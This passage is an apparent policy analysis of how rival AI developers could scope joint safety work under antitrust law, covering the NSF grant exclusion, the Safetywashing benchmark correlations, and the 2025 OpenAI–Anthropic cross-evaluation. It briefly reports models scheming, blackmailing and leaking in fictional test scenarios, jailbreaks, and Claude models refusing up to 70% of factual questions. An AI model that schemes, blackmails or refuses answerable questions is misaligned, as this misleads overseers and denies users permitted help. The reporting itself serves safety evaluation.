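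Expiry dates instead remove entries unless somebody acts to keep them. If every entry lapsed after two years, safe exploration would probably have disappeared long ago, and the partners would have had to justify keeping scalable oversight. But people can withhold renewal to get something else in return, as the 2015 cybersecurity law shows. A developer could refuse to renew an entry on incident reports until its partner shared more test results, and useful work would stop in the meantime.

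A contract would probably work best with a closed list of topics, a yearly review and a quick way to make temporary additions. An independent reviewer could add an urgent topic for 90 days and publish the reason, and the partners would decide at the next review whether to keep it. This process should not be able to change the conduct exclusions, so that nobody can add price or release dates to the list as urgent topics.

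## Excluding capability work: a US grant programme and attempts to measure the boundary

A capability exclusion specifies the work that partners may not do together, unlike a topic list, which specifies the work they may do. Grant-makers have used such exclusions to decide which research to fund, and since 2024 researchers have tried to measure the boundary between safety and capability work.

### The exclusion in the NSF programme

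In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds academic research, invited proposals on making machine learning systems safe. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years to universities and non-profit organisations. Two philanthropic funders were partners in the programme, and one, Open Philanthropy, recommended a $5 million grant towards it.

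The call excluded any proposal that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics unrelated to safety", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a metric. A proposal to make self-driving cars hit fewer pedestrians by raising the ordinary accuracy of their image classifier would therefore be out of scope. A proposal to make the classifier detect unfamiliar inputs, so that the car can slow down, would be in scope.

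A post announcing the programme, *USD20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, said the call excluded research with "high capabilities externalities", meaning large side effects on what AI can do. The call's actual exclusion is narrower and covers projects that make systems safer by improving their performance, regardless of their other effects. A tool for seeing inside a model would be in scope even if it helped developers build stronger models more than it helped them find hidden flaws, because its safety benefit does not depend on better performance. The call even invited work on "improving the performance by directly adapting the systems' internal logic". Companies that copied the NSF sentence into a contract would therefore not restrict research because of its side effects on capabilities.

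NSF gave reviewers little help in applying the exclusion. A programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts judged each proposal on its potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society, which are NSF's two standard criteria. They also considered four programme-specific criteria: the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and the validation plan. None of these criteria covered whether the exclusion applied, and the call did not define "primarily".

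The safety plan probably screened out much of the capability work instead. Applicants had to define safety in plain English, state the conditions under which it would hold, and explain how they would test it. A team that could offer only higher accuracy would struggle to write that section. NSF treats reviews as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many proposals the exclusion stopped.

In the first round, NSF divided $10.9 million among 11 projects. Many concerned physical systems, such as robots, power grids and self-driving cars. Harvard researchers sought mathematical guarantees for generative AI such as ChatGPT. Researchers at the University of Virginia planned to search for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improve the software to prevent those failures from recurring. This would also make the software a better product, but the exclusion did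 not rule out the project because the improvement would come from removing dangerous failures.

The grant holders' backgrounds made the boundary easier to draw. According to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), most of them came from control theory, formal methods (proving mathematically that software behaves correctly) or the study of machines run by software. Engineers in these fields can often define safety separately from performance. For example, they can require that a drone never hit the ceiling, however fast it flies.

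The boundary is harder to draw for language models. At a February 2025 workshop of grant holders and other researchers, participants gave the absence of hallucinations, or confident false statements, as an example of what safety could mean in generative AI. The workshop report also listed better factuality and logical reasoning in large models as an area critical to safety, though improving logical reasoning is very close to improving general capability. The workshop awarded no grants, so it broke no rule, but it shows how easily sincere researchers can move from safety into capability work.

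### Other funders' tests

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on the safety of interacting AI agents, has a stricter exclusion. Its *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out "capability advancement", or work aimed primarily at making agents more capable without a clear safety motivation. A project is out of scope "regardless of framing" if its main contribution is a system that performs a task better and its safety analysis is "secondary or post hoc".

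That last phrase helps guard against pretext, because a reviewer can look at what the project would produce and ignore its title. But the reference to motivation brings back the question of motive, which a capability exclusion was supposed to avoid. The foundation also says it wants to fund work that markets would not do anyway. This rule is sensible for a charity with limited money but would suit rival companies badly, since a company may have good commercial reasons to prevent jailbreaks and still benefit from doing so jointly.

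Another funder considered how researchers would divide their effort. When it invited proposals to measure what AI agents can do, its representative Max Nadeau acknowledged that researchers would sometimes have to build a capable agent first. He expected them to spend "the majority of the effort" on measurement, according to an episode of The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that reads out online posts. The episode gives the example of developers whose flagship project was an agent that writes software by itself. Reviewers can check a budget more easily than a motive, but a small share of the effort can still produce a powerful agent.

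### How *Safetywashing* measured the boundary

All these tests rely on somebody's judgement. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace that judgement with measurement. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains. If models score better on a safety benchmark simply because they are more capable, a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

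Their method for language models has four steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores along which the models differed most. This sum is each model's capabilities score. It captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results.
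3. They tested the models on safety benchmarks and, where necessary, reversed the scores so that higher always meant safer.
4. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores, which compares the order of the models. A figure of 100% means that the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest, and so on. A figure of −100% means that the order is exactly reversed, and 0% means that the two orders are unrelated.

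Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the amount of computing used to train each model, and usually found a similar pattern. They called correlations below 40% low. For comparison, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

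| Area | What the benchmarks test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with preferences | Which answers people, or AI judges, prefer | 62%, 79% |
| Machine ethics | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| Machine ethics | Harmful choices in text games; repeating the user's opinion | −50%, −67% |
| Bias | Stereotypes and unequal decisions | −37%, 29%, 33% |
| Truthfulness | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
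| Scalable oversight | Hard science questions; long passages | 78%, 89% |
| Calibration | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 20% or 96%, depending on the formula |
| Robustness | Altered or deliberately tricky text | 46%, 66%, 82% |
| Robustness | Jailbreaks | −28%, −31%, −43% |
| Weapons knowledge | Lack of knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −88%, −81%, −86% |

The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on one general-knowledge test, not with the full capabilities score. Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with general capability.

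How strongly calibration correlates with capability can depend on the formula used to measure calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right 90% of the time and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, adds a term for the remaining uncertainty to the calibration error. That term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the first model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the second, so the more accurate model wrongly appears better calibrated. A formula without the extra term had a correlation of only 20%.

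The results do not match the NSF programme's scope well. Resistance to jailbreaks was among the areas most clearly separate from capability, but the NSF call had excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. The boundary also remained unmeasured for much of the work that NSF wanted. The call had welcomed methods for inspecting a model's internal logic and for detecting anomalies, but Ren and colleagues tested neither area because both lacked well-established benchmarks.

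### Later tests

These figures are from 2024 and the models are now old. Later studies give a more complicated picture. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models were towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 10% between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *PropensityBench* used this rating to measure general capability, whereas Ren and colleagues had used the same leaderboard, under its earlier name, as a benchmark of alignment.

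*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the correlation between safety and capability scores can depend on the scoring rule and on which models are included. One of its tests asks a model to judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. When the researchers gave equal weight to recognising unsafe and harmless records, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was 71%. When they scored only the recognition of harmless records, it was 16%. That second figure was 85% when they had tested only nine models, and it fell as they added more.

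*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, partly supports the 2024 result. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which proved usable. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, and whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, were clear exceptions.

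Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's scoring method often predicted its results better than the concept it was supposed to measure did. Results from a multiple-choice test of refusal were more like those from other multiple-choice tests than those from free-response tests of refusal. An area of safety research could therefore look like capability work partly because its researchers tend to use multiple-choice tests.

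### A clause with a numerical limit

Suppose two developers nevertheless use the 2024 figures in a contract: "The parties shall not work together in any area of safety whose benchmarks have an average correlation with capability above 40%."

The clause would exclude preference training (70% on average), truthfulness (81%) and scalable oversight (83%), which has been on safety agendas since 2016. It would allow work on robustness (15%), bias (8%), machine ethics (about −12%) and weapons knowledge (−85%). Calibration would be excluded, at 58%, if the partners averaged the two formulas, but allowed if they used only the better one.

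These averages hide large differences between benchmarks. Robustness passes because the negative figures for jailbreaks cancel out the high figures for tricky text. The partners could avoid this by applying the limit to each benchmark separately. Where they set the limit would then matter little, since only one benchmark in the table falls between 40% and 60%. Which benchmarks, scoring rules and models they choose matters far more. For example, the test of unsafe records studied by Wang and colleagues would have failed at 85% with nine models and passed at 16% with twenty.

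A careless drafter could also get the direction of the scores wrong. The figures for weapons knowledge are strongly negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores, giving higher scores to models that know less about weapons. Many tests of dangerous capabilities instead give higher scores to more dangerous models, and those scores would rise with general capability. Applied to those scores, the clause would ban joint tests of whether models can help with biological weapons, which the partners probably did not intend to exclude.

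A more basic problem is that a correlation across existing models does not show what effect a particular project will have. Suppose three models score 50, 60 and 70 on capability and 55, 65 and 75 on truthfulness. They rank in the same order on both, so the correlation is 100%. Two developers then train the middle model to admit when it does not know an answer. Its truthfulness rises from 65 to 80 and its capability stays at 60, but the clause still forbids the project.

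The clause can also allow work that raises capability. It permits joint work on jailbreak resistance because that resistance is not positively correlated with capability. But two developers might invent a better way to train models on difficult prompts, and find that it both prevents jailbreaks and raises the general capability score from 60 to 68.

A correlation can arise simply because newer models are more capable and have also had more safety training. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the *Safetywashing* work by some of its researchers, and added that somebody could lower a correlation by choosing more models with particular safety training. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations do not show a causal connection, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which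 safety problems will remain as models improve. That is a reasonable use, but the correlations were never meant to decide whether a particular project is lawful or permitted.

As a contract term, the limit would also stop partners from continuing joint work that had succeeded. According to adamk and colleagues, the ideal is to find training techniques that make as many safety properties as possible improve along with capability. If two developers found such a technique for preventing jailbreaks and everyone adopted it, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability would rise, and the clause would forbid them to keep working on it together. A funder might sensibly move its money to an unsolved problem then, but partners may still need to maintain a method that works.

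Comparing the same model before and after the work would be a much better test. Ren and colleagues say that researchers have often ignored norms of this kind, but partners can make one binding in a contract. They could choose the capability benchmarks in advance, try the method on a small model and stop if capability rose by more than an agreed amount. But a small trial may not predict the effect on a large model, and both sides will already know the method by the time they have a result.

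### Can safety and capability be separated at all?

Some people would say that better measurement cannot help, because much safety work is capability work. The usual example is preference training, the method behind ChatGPT. People prefer answers that are correct, well written and useful, so training a model towards their preferences also makes it more competent. Ren and colleagues make this argument, and their high figures for preference benchmarks support it.

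Preference training improves safety and usefulness at once, whereas interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, produces knowledge that people can use for either. Researchers may be able to suppress the part of a model responsible for deception once they find it, or improve the part responsible for arithmetic, and the tools could be the same. A lawyer reading the research proposal cannot reliably tell which will happen.

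A third version concerns robustness. *Safetywashing* argues that unreliability kept self-driving cars off most roads, so making them more robust would also make them more capable. The same is true of any product that customers reject because it is unsafe. On this view, strictly excluding capability work would limit partners to safety work for which there is no customer demand.

The usual reply is that the line does not have to be perfect. Funders and parties to a contract can judge a project by its main effect, as NSF did with "primarily" and the Cooperative AI Foundation does with a project's "primary contribution". A method for making models refuse questions about nerve agents may slightly improve how they follow other instructions, but most people could easily say what it is mainly for. Disputes would be limited to a smaller group of projects with mixed effects.

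Another reply is to ask what the project adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues call work "differential safety progress" if it improves a model's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. Preference training on general helpfulness would add little, because developers already do it to improve their products. Training a model not to flatter its users would add more, since in the 2024 figures flattery got worse as models became more capable.

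Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that safety can vary independently of capability. They found that models with similar general-knowledge scores differed considerably in safety from one developer to another, both in resisting jailbreaks and in avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. If safety only reflected capability, models with similar capability should have been about equally safe. They do not claim to know the cause of the differences, and their knowledge tests may miss other abilities.

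The replies convincingly answer the claim that no line exists, and they hold for many individual projects. They are less convincing about interpretability, where the main effect may depend on who uses the results and when. The main-effect test also ignores how large the other effects are. Suppose a joint project cuts successful jailbreaks from 10% to 1% and also makes training a third cheaper. Its main effect may well be on safety, but the partners have also shared one of the industry's most commercially valuable discoveries. The marginal test would count that discovery, but it requires the partners to estimate what each would have discovered alone, which neither will want to reveal.

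A contract could reduce this problem by applying the exclusion to results as well as projects. The partners could work on jailbreaks together but agree in advance that a discovery about cheaper training stays with the partner that made it, which doesn't have to explain it to the other. This would not undo an accidental disclosure, but it would give engineers a reason to stop and ask before sharing a result.

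### Who gains from a dispute over the line

A developer that is ahead usually gains from a broad exclusion of capability work. If its rival asks for an interpretability tool, the leader can refuse to share it, saying that it would make the rival's models more capable. The rival gains from a narrow exclusion and will describe the same tool as a way to find hidden flaws. Both descriptions may be accurate. If the leader later wants the rival's collection of difficult prompts, each company may use the argument that the other made about the tool.

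The rule for handling disputed work while the partners disagree can therefore matter more than the definition. A contract that forbids doubtful work until both partners approve it gives a veto to whoever holds the information. If the contract instead allows such work until a reviewer objects, the partner who wants the information has the advantage, and the objection may come too late. An independent reviewer with a short deadline, such as two weeks, would reduce both advantages.

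People outside the partnership also have an interest in what is labelled safety work. Ren and colleagues describe companies that report safety scores correlated with capability to look responsible, and researchers who present their work as safety research to attract grants. They also think work by well-known safety teams is often counted as safety research because of who did it. A company may therefore publicly describe a project as safety work but call it capability work when a partner asks for the results.

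A plaintiff could use such a contradiction. US antitrust law does not treat joint capability research as worse than joint safety research, so a company would not break the law merely by breaking its own capability exclusion. But a judge who learned that the partners had ignored one limit in their contract might doubt their assurances about the others. The partners also need to make clear that the exclusion covers only joint work. "The parties shall not do capability research" is an agreement between competitors to stop improving their products, which is what the subscribers suing the AI companies complain about. Adding "together" after "research" makes it a limit on the collaboration instead.

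### When AI systems do the research

A capability exclusion becomes much harder to apply when AI systems do the research, because an AI system that can do safety research can usually do capability research too. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, has invited AI safety grant proposals for open-source agents that read papers, generate hypotheses and design or run experiments. It wants agents that people can adapt to different fields. Such an agent might be out of scope under the Cooperative AI Foundation's test, however, because the main contribution is a system that performs a task better.

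adamk and colleagues warn that if AI systems automate AI research, developers may reserve only a little computing power for safety, and argue that they should not spend it on goals that amount to making models more intelligent. This is a good argument for some exclusion of capability work, but a strict exclusion could prevent developers from jointly building the automated researchers that might allow safety work to keep up.

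The tests that funders use now would also work less well. A rule about where researchers spend most of their effort means little if an agent can run a hundred extra experiments overnight at little cost. Reviewing each project in advance works only if people propose a manageable number of projects. If agents ran 1,000 experiments a week, a reviewer who misjudged 2% of them would misclassify 20 every week. An agent told to prevent jailbreaks could also discover a better general training method that nobody had proposed looking for.

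Partners could deal with part of this by sharing results but not agents. Each developer would run safety experiments with its own AI system on its own computers, and would send the other only the findings that passed a check, such as a newly discovered weakness and a way to repair it. The check would still require judgement, but reviewers would classify a few finished results instead of thousands of experiments. Both developers would have to build and run their own automated researchers, which would duplicate work, and a smaller partner might not be able to afford one.

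## Six joint projects tested against the three kinds of clause

Lawyers usually draft a scope clause with a few projects in mind, but the partners later have to apply it to others. Suppose two leading AI developers are choosing between three versions for their contract:

- **Purpose:** "The parties may do joint work whose main purpose is to reduce a severe risk from AI, such as mass casualties or loss of human control."
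- **Topic list:** "The parties may work together on safety tests, defences against jailbreaks, interpretability and reports of attacks on AI models, and on no other subject."
- **Capability exclusion:** "The parties may do any joint work except work that is likely to make AI models more capable in general."

The developers are considering six joint projects. They want to test each other's released models, and later their unreleased ones. They also want to share a method of preference training that makes models more useful as well as safer, and an interpretability tool that also helps engineers find ordinary bugs faster. The fifth project is to pool data on accounts they suspect of distillation. The sixth is to delay their next models by 60 days while each developer repairs a safeguard that fails to block questions about weapons.

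### What OpenAI and Anthropic tested in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic tried the first of these projects in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model and would have interfered with the tests. They kept the safe behaviour trained into the models, which was part of what the tests were meant to measure.

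| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Obeying the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | The Claude models did slightly better than o3 and much better than the other OpenAI models |
| Keeping a password secret | Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Not making up facts | The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more |
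| Not scheming, or deceptively pursuing a goal of its own | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least |

OpenAI warned that these were not exact comparisons. In the first test, people had found the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, which put those models at a disadvantage. The automatic grader also made mistakes, and in one jailbreak test the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for those mistakes. All the tests were deliberately difficult, so they do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use.

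Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models included whistleblowing and cooperation with misuse. According to OpenAI, the tests confirmed that o3 was robust in many difficult scenarios and revealed weaknesses, most of which OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI also valued the tests in areas it had not prioritized, such as "Spirituality & Gratitude".

Neither company had to give away much. OpenAI ran its tests through a public API that any customer could pay to use, so its main gain from being a partner was the relaxed safeguards. Some of the results were still commercially useful. An OpenAI salesperson could tell customers that Claude had declined to answer most of a difficult factual test. But customers could read the same report, including its finding that OpenAI's models made up more answers, and use it to choose between the products. Private test results would not give customers that benefit.

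Shortly after these tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said the two events were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

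### Why unreleased models are harder

The exercise left out GPT-5 because OpenAI had not yet released it, but by the time the companies published their results, GPT-5 was on the market as OpenAI's newest model. Testing models before release would avoid this problem and give the developer time to repair a flaw before anyone could exploit it. Felstead suggests the companies may have kept to released models because they feared attention from regulators.

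OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to agreeing on another round of tests, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* (September 2026). Ehsan (2026), relying on a summary of the news coverage, writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the deal reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

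Antitrust law may not have been the obstacle. That same month Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the company did not need an antitrust exemption to coordinate with Anthropic and Google on safety, according to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*. Ehsan offers three commercial explanations. First, a tester learns where its rival's model fails, which is normally a trade secret. Second, it collects answers it could use for distillation. Third, if the tester gives a written warning of a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, people who are later harmed can use the warning in court. Elon Musk said the liability in such a case "would be enormous".

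A scope clause can limit what a tester does with secrets and answers, but it can't remove the warning from the record. A developer's lawyers might therefore advise against joint tests that every version of the clause allows.

### The eighteen results

In the table, "admitted" means only that the contract would allow the project, not that the project is lawful.

| Project | Purpose | Topic list | Capability exclusion | Likely objector |
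|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | Admitted: the main aim is to find dangerous behaviour | Admitted: these are safety tests | Admitted: testing a model does not improve it | A participant worried about copying or bad publicity |
| Testing unreleased models | Admitted: the aim is the same | Admitted: the subject is the same | Disputed: the tester could use the answers to improve its own models | A participant, or an enforcer if the companies discuss release plans |
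| Preference training | Disputed: it may mainly serve safety or usefulness | Excluded: the list has no entry for general training methods | Excluded: it makes models better at most tasks | The participant with the better method |
| Interpretability tool | Disputed: engineers can look for deception or for ordinary bugs | Admitted: the list names interpretability | Disputed: faster debugging may lead to more capable models | The participant with the better tool |
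| Pooled account data | Disputed: the aim may be security or revenue | Disputed: distillation may not be an "attack" | Admitted: catching copiers does not improve the participants' models | A private plaintiff, such as a customer who loses an account |
| 60-day delay | Disputed: it allows repairs but also protects current sales | Excluded: the list does not cover release decisions | Admitted: no model becomes more capable | An enforcer, or subscribers who wait longer for a better product |

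Of the 18 results, eight are admissions, seven are disputes and three are exclusions. The purpose clause leaves four projects in dispute and excludes none. The topic list leaves only one in dispute but excludes two, preference training and the delay. The capability exclusion leaves two in dispute and excludes only preference training.

Most of these projects are hard cases, so disputes would be less common in everyday work. For example, all three clauses would allow a warning about a jailbreak that makes models explain how to build a weapon.

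Small changes in wording would also change the results. If the topic list included "training methods that prevent harm", the developers could argue about preference training instead of having to drop it. A purpose clause that required an "exclusive purpose", as the July bill does, would probably exclude preference training instead of leaving it in dispute.

The clauses identify antitrust risk poorly. The capability exclusion permits the 60-day delay, the riskiest of the six projects under antitrust law. The purpose clause and the topic list don't distinguish tests of unreleased models from tests of released ones, although a rival could learn only from the former when the next model will appear and how good it will be.

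### Why four of the projects divide the clauses

The dispute over preference training depends partly on what the developers share. People might rate a model's answers to questions about nerve agents, which concern a severe risk, or its drafts of office emails, which don't. The same training method works for both. The developers could avoid most of the dispute by sharing only the rated answers about weapons, not their training methods. The purpose clause would allow that project, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that it counts as a defence against jailbreaks under the topic list.

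Sharing less does not work as well for the interpretability tool, because engineers use the same tool to look for deception and for ordinary bugs. After a year, the partners could count how often they had used it for each purpose. If nine uses in ten were ordinary debugging, it would be hard to argue that the tool was mainly for safety. But they have to classify the project before they have those figures.

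Someone who objects to the pooling of account data may have no say in the contract. Suppose a university buys access to two models for research on distillation, and both developers close its accounts after comparing records. The university would ask whether the developers had agreed to refuse its business, and would care little whether their contract allowed them to exchange the records.

The 60-day delay raises the same problem on a larger scale, and the companies' finances could make it harder to separate their safety motives from their commercial ones. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading towards potentially record-breaking public share sales, although OpenAI had put off its own beyond 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. A plaintiff who found a message about keeping a rival's new model off the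 market until after a share sale would have strong evidence of a commercial motive.

Better contract wording helps most with the first four projects, because objections to them usually come from a participant and an arbitrator can settle them by interpreting the contract. Objections to the last two usually come from an outsider, and a court would consider the effect on competition whatever the contract said.

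### A combined clause

The developers could instead combine the three approaches:

1. "The parties may do joint work whose main purpose is to reduce a severe risk from AI. Examples are safety tests, defences against jailbreaks, interpretability and reports of attacks on AI models."
2. "Whatever the purpose, the parties shall not agree on prices, customers, output, release dates or how far any party may exceed a safety standard. They may exchange confidential information about products or customers only if the written project description requires it, and each party shall decide alone how to act on the results."
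3. "If a party objects that a new training method or tool would make AI models more capable in general, the parties may share it only after a trial in which it raises the agreed capability scores by no more than the agreed amount."

The first paragraph makes purpose the test for every project. The listed topics are only examples, so the developers can work on a new danger without amending the contract.

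The second paragraph has to override the first, because some anticompetitive agreements have a sincere safety purpose. Felstead gives the example of developers who promise not to undercut each other's prices so that they can keep paying for safety research. That promise is price-fixing, even though it might satisfy the first paragraph.

The third paragraph applies only when somebody objects, because a trial of every project would waste time. A participant could still stall its partner by objecting. The contract could discourage this by making the objector pay for any trial that the method or tool passes.

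Between the participants, this clause settles four of the seven disputed results:

- **Testing unreleased models (capability exclusion):** admitted. The tests do not produce a training method or tool to share, so the third paragraph does not apply. The second limits what the tester may learn about the product.
- **Preference training (purpose):** settled by a trial, if the method is meant to reduce a severe risk. Suppose the agreed limit is one point. The developers may share a method that raises a small model's capability score from 50 to 50.4, but not one that raises it to 54. If an outside evaluator runs the trial, the inventor does not have to reveal the method to its rival first.
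- **Pooled account data (topic list):** settled, because the list is now only a set of examples. Nobody has to decide whether distillation is an "attack".
- **The 60-day delay (purpose):** excluded. The second paragraph forbids agreements on release dates, however good the reason.

Three results are still disputed. Two concern the interpretability tool, because its main purpose is uncertain and a trial is hard to design. The tool changes what engineers can do, whereas a training method changes a model directly. The developers could give the tool to one of two teams and compare the models each team produced after a month, but one team might have better engineers, and the partners would then argue about that. The third disputed result concerns whether the pooled account data serves security or revenue.

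Excluding the delay provides certainty, but the loss may be large if a coordinated pause is as valuable as Felstead thinks. Developers who wanted a pause would need a separate agreement, which no US statute currently protects.

Developers can still slow down individually. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work. Felstead notes that courts do not treat tacit coordination, in which rivals respond to one another, as an agreement under Section 1. But the leading developers had signed a joint letter about pacing AI, which a plaintiff could cite as a sign that they were doing more than responding to one another.

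Joint tests could also delay a release without any agreement to do so. Suppose Anthropic finds that an unreleased OpenAI model gives accurate instructions for making a nerve agent, and reports this in writing. OpenAI would be free to release the model on time, but the liability that Musk described would give it a strong reason to fix the flaw first. The combined clause would permit this delay because OpenAI would be deciding alone, but it would not permit Anthropic to promise to hold back its own model in return.

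### Written descriptions and publication

The remaining disputes depend largely on who sees the information and how they use it. The developers can control both better through procedures than through further drafting.

Before each project begins, the developers could write a one- or two-page description naming the severe risk, the question the researchers want to answer, the people involved, the information each side will receive and the date the project ends. For the interpretability tool, they might write, "Find internal signals that appear before two named models give deceptive answers." If one developer then used the tool mainly to speed up work on its products, its partner could cite the description. The developers could also send the description to the Justice Department with a request for a business review letter.

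The description should also cover publication, which can cause disputes even when the tester is not a competitor. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators published, out of concern for trade secrets. That concern is reasonable, but a general veto over publication would resemble the American carmakers' rule that no company could publish its data on pollution controls without the others' consent. A narrower rule would give the developer 14 days to ask for trade secrets to be removed, but no right to remove embarrassing results.

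### Separated teams

Separated teams keep a rival's information away from the people who could profit from it. The researchers who test an unreleased model would not work on prices, sales or release plans, and would wait several months before moving to a job that did. They would store the results where product managers could not open them. In the 2025 quarrel over Claude, Anthropic could cut off one OpenAI team while its own researcher hoped the safety team would keep its access, which would have been harder if the same people had done both kinds of work.

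For unreleased models, the developer can also keep a record of every question the tester asks. Musk proposed this as a check on distillation, according to *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, 李's Chinese report on Musk's plan for rivals to test each other's models before release. With this record, the developer could tell a tester that asked 200 questions about pathogens from one that asked two million about everything. But the record would not show how the tester used the answers.

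Pooled account data needs stricter separation, because it can identify each developer's customers. An outside firm could compare the developers' lists of suspicious accounts. Suppose one developer sends it 10,000 suspicious accounts and the other sends 8,000, and the firm finds that 300 on each list behave in the same unusual way. It would tell each developer which 300 of its own accounts had matched, but share nothing about the other developer's accounts. Each would then investigate its matched accounts and decide alone whether to close them. This would not establish whether the developers' aim was security or revenue, but it would leave them with much less information to misuse.

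Developers could go further and have someone other than a rival run the tests. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers.

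An independent tester can also safely receive more access than a competitor can. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the EU's code of practice for AI, which expects outside evaluators to follow strict security and confidentiality rules. In return, they get access to a model's internal signals, its written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Few developers would willingly show all of that to their closest rival. But an independent body may lack the tests that a rival has developed for its own models, and such tests were what made the 2025 exercise useful. Developers could give the body their tests directly or make them open source, as Musk has suggested for such tools.

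### Outside lawyers

Outside lawyers are most useful in meetings where people speak freely. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that in July 2026 Musk suggested the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to "just discuss any safety and security issues". Such calls could spread warnings quickly, but with such an open agenda, a conversation about a model's dangerous ability could easily turn into one about when the model will be ready. An outside lawyer could approve an agenda beforehand, listen to the call, stop any discussion of when a model will be ready, and keep a record of what people said.

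The companies pay these lawyers, so their presence proves little about the companies' intentions. The lawyers may also miss the commercial importance of a technical detail. A lawyer at the German carmakers' meetings would have recognised a discussion of prices, but might have taken the size of an AdBlue tank for ordinary engineering. An engineer who works for neither company should therefore attend the meetings about unreleased models and tell the lawyer when a technical answer reveals a product plan.

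### A named decision-maker

The contract also has to say who decides when the participants disagree about whether a project is permitted. A committee with equal numbers from each company may deadlock on the disputed projects. The developers could instead name one person in advance, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, and agree to accept that person's rulings on scope. That person would publish a short reason for each ruling, without confidential details, so that later projects could rely on it.

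The decision-maker should have no other powers. Suppose the contract also let this person order both developers to pause whenever one of their models failed a safety test. Felstead points out that this may work like a joint restriction on output, because one company's failure would stop another company's product. Even if the developers could defend the pause under the rule of reason, a lawsuit over it could put the rest of the collaboration in doubt.

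### Expiry and review

Every project should have an end date. Joint tests of a particular model might end when its developer releases it, and the exchange of account data might end after six months. To continue, the developers would write a new description explaining what they had learned and why they still needed to work together. Someone outside the project would compare it with the old one. This would make it easy to spot, for example, an interpretability project that began as a study of deception and now listed "faster product development" among its benefits.

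The end date has to depend on something people can check, and OpenAI's charter shows why that is difficult. The company promises to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close, before OpenAI does, to building AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. Felstead objects that the charter defines neither that kind of project nor how close it must come. The charter's one example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, requires a forecast that informed people could easily disagree about. A joint project meant to last "until the risk is under control" would have the same defect, and the partner that gained most from continuing could always say the risk remained.
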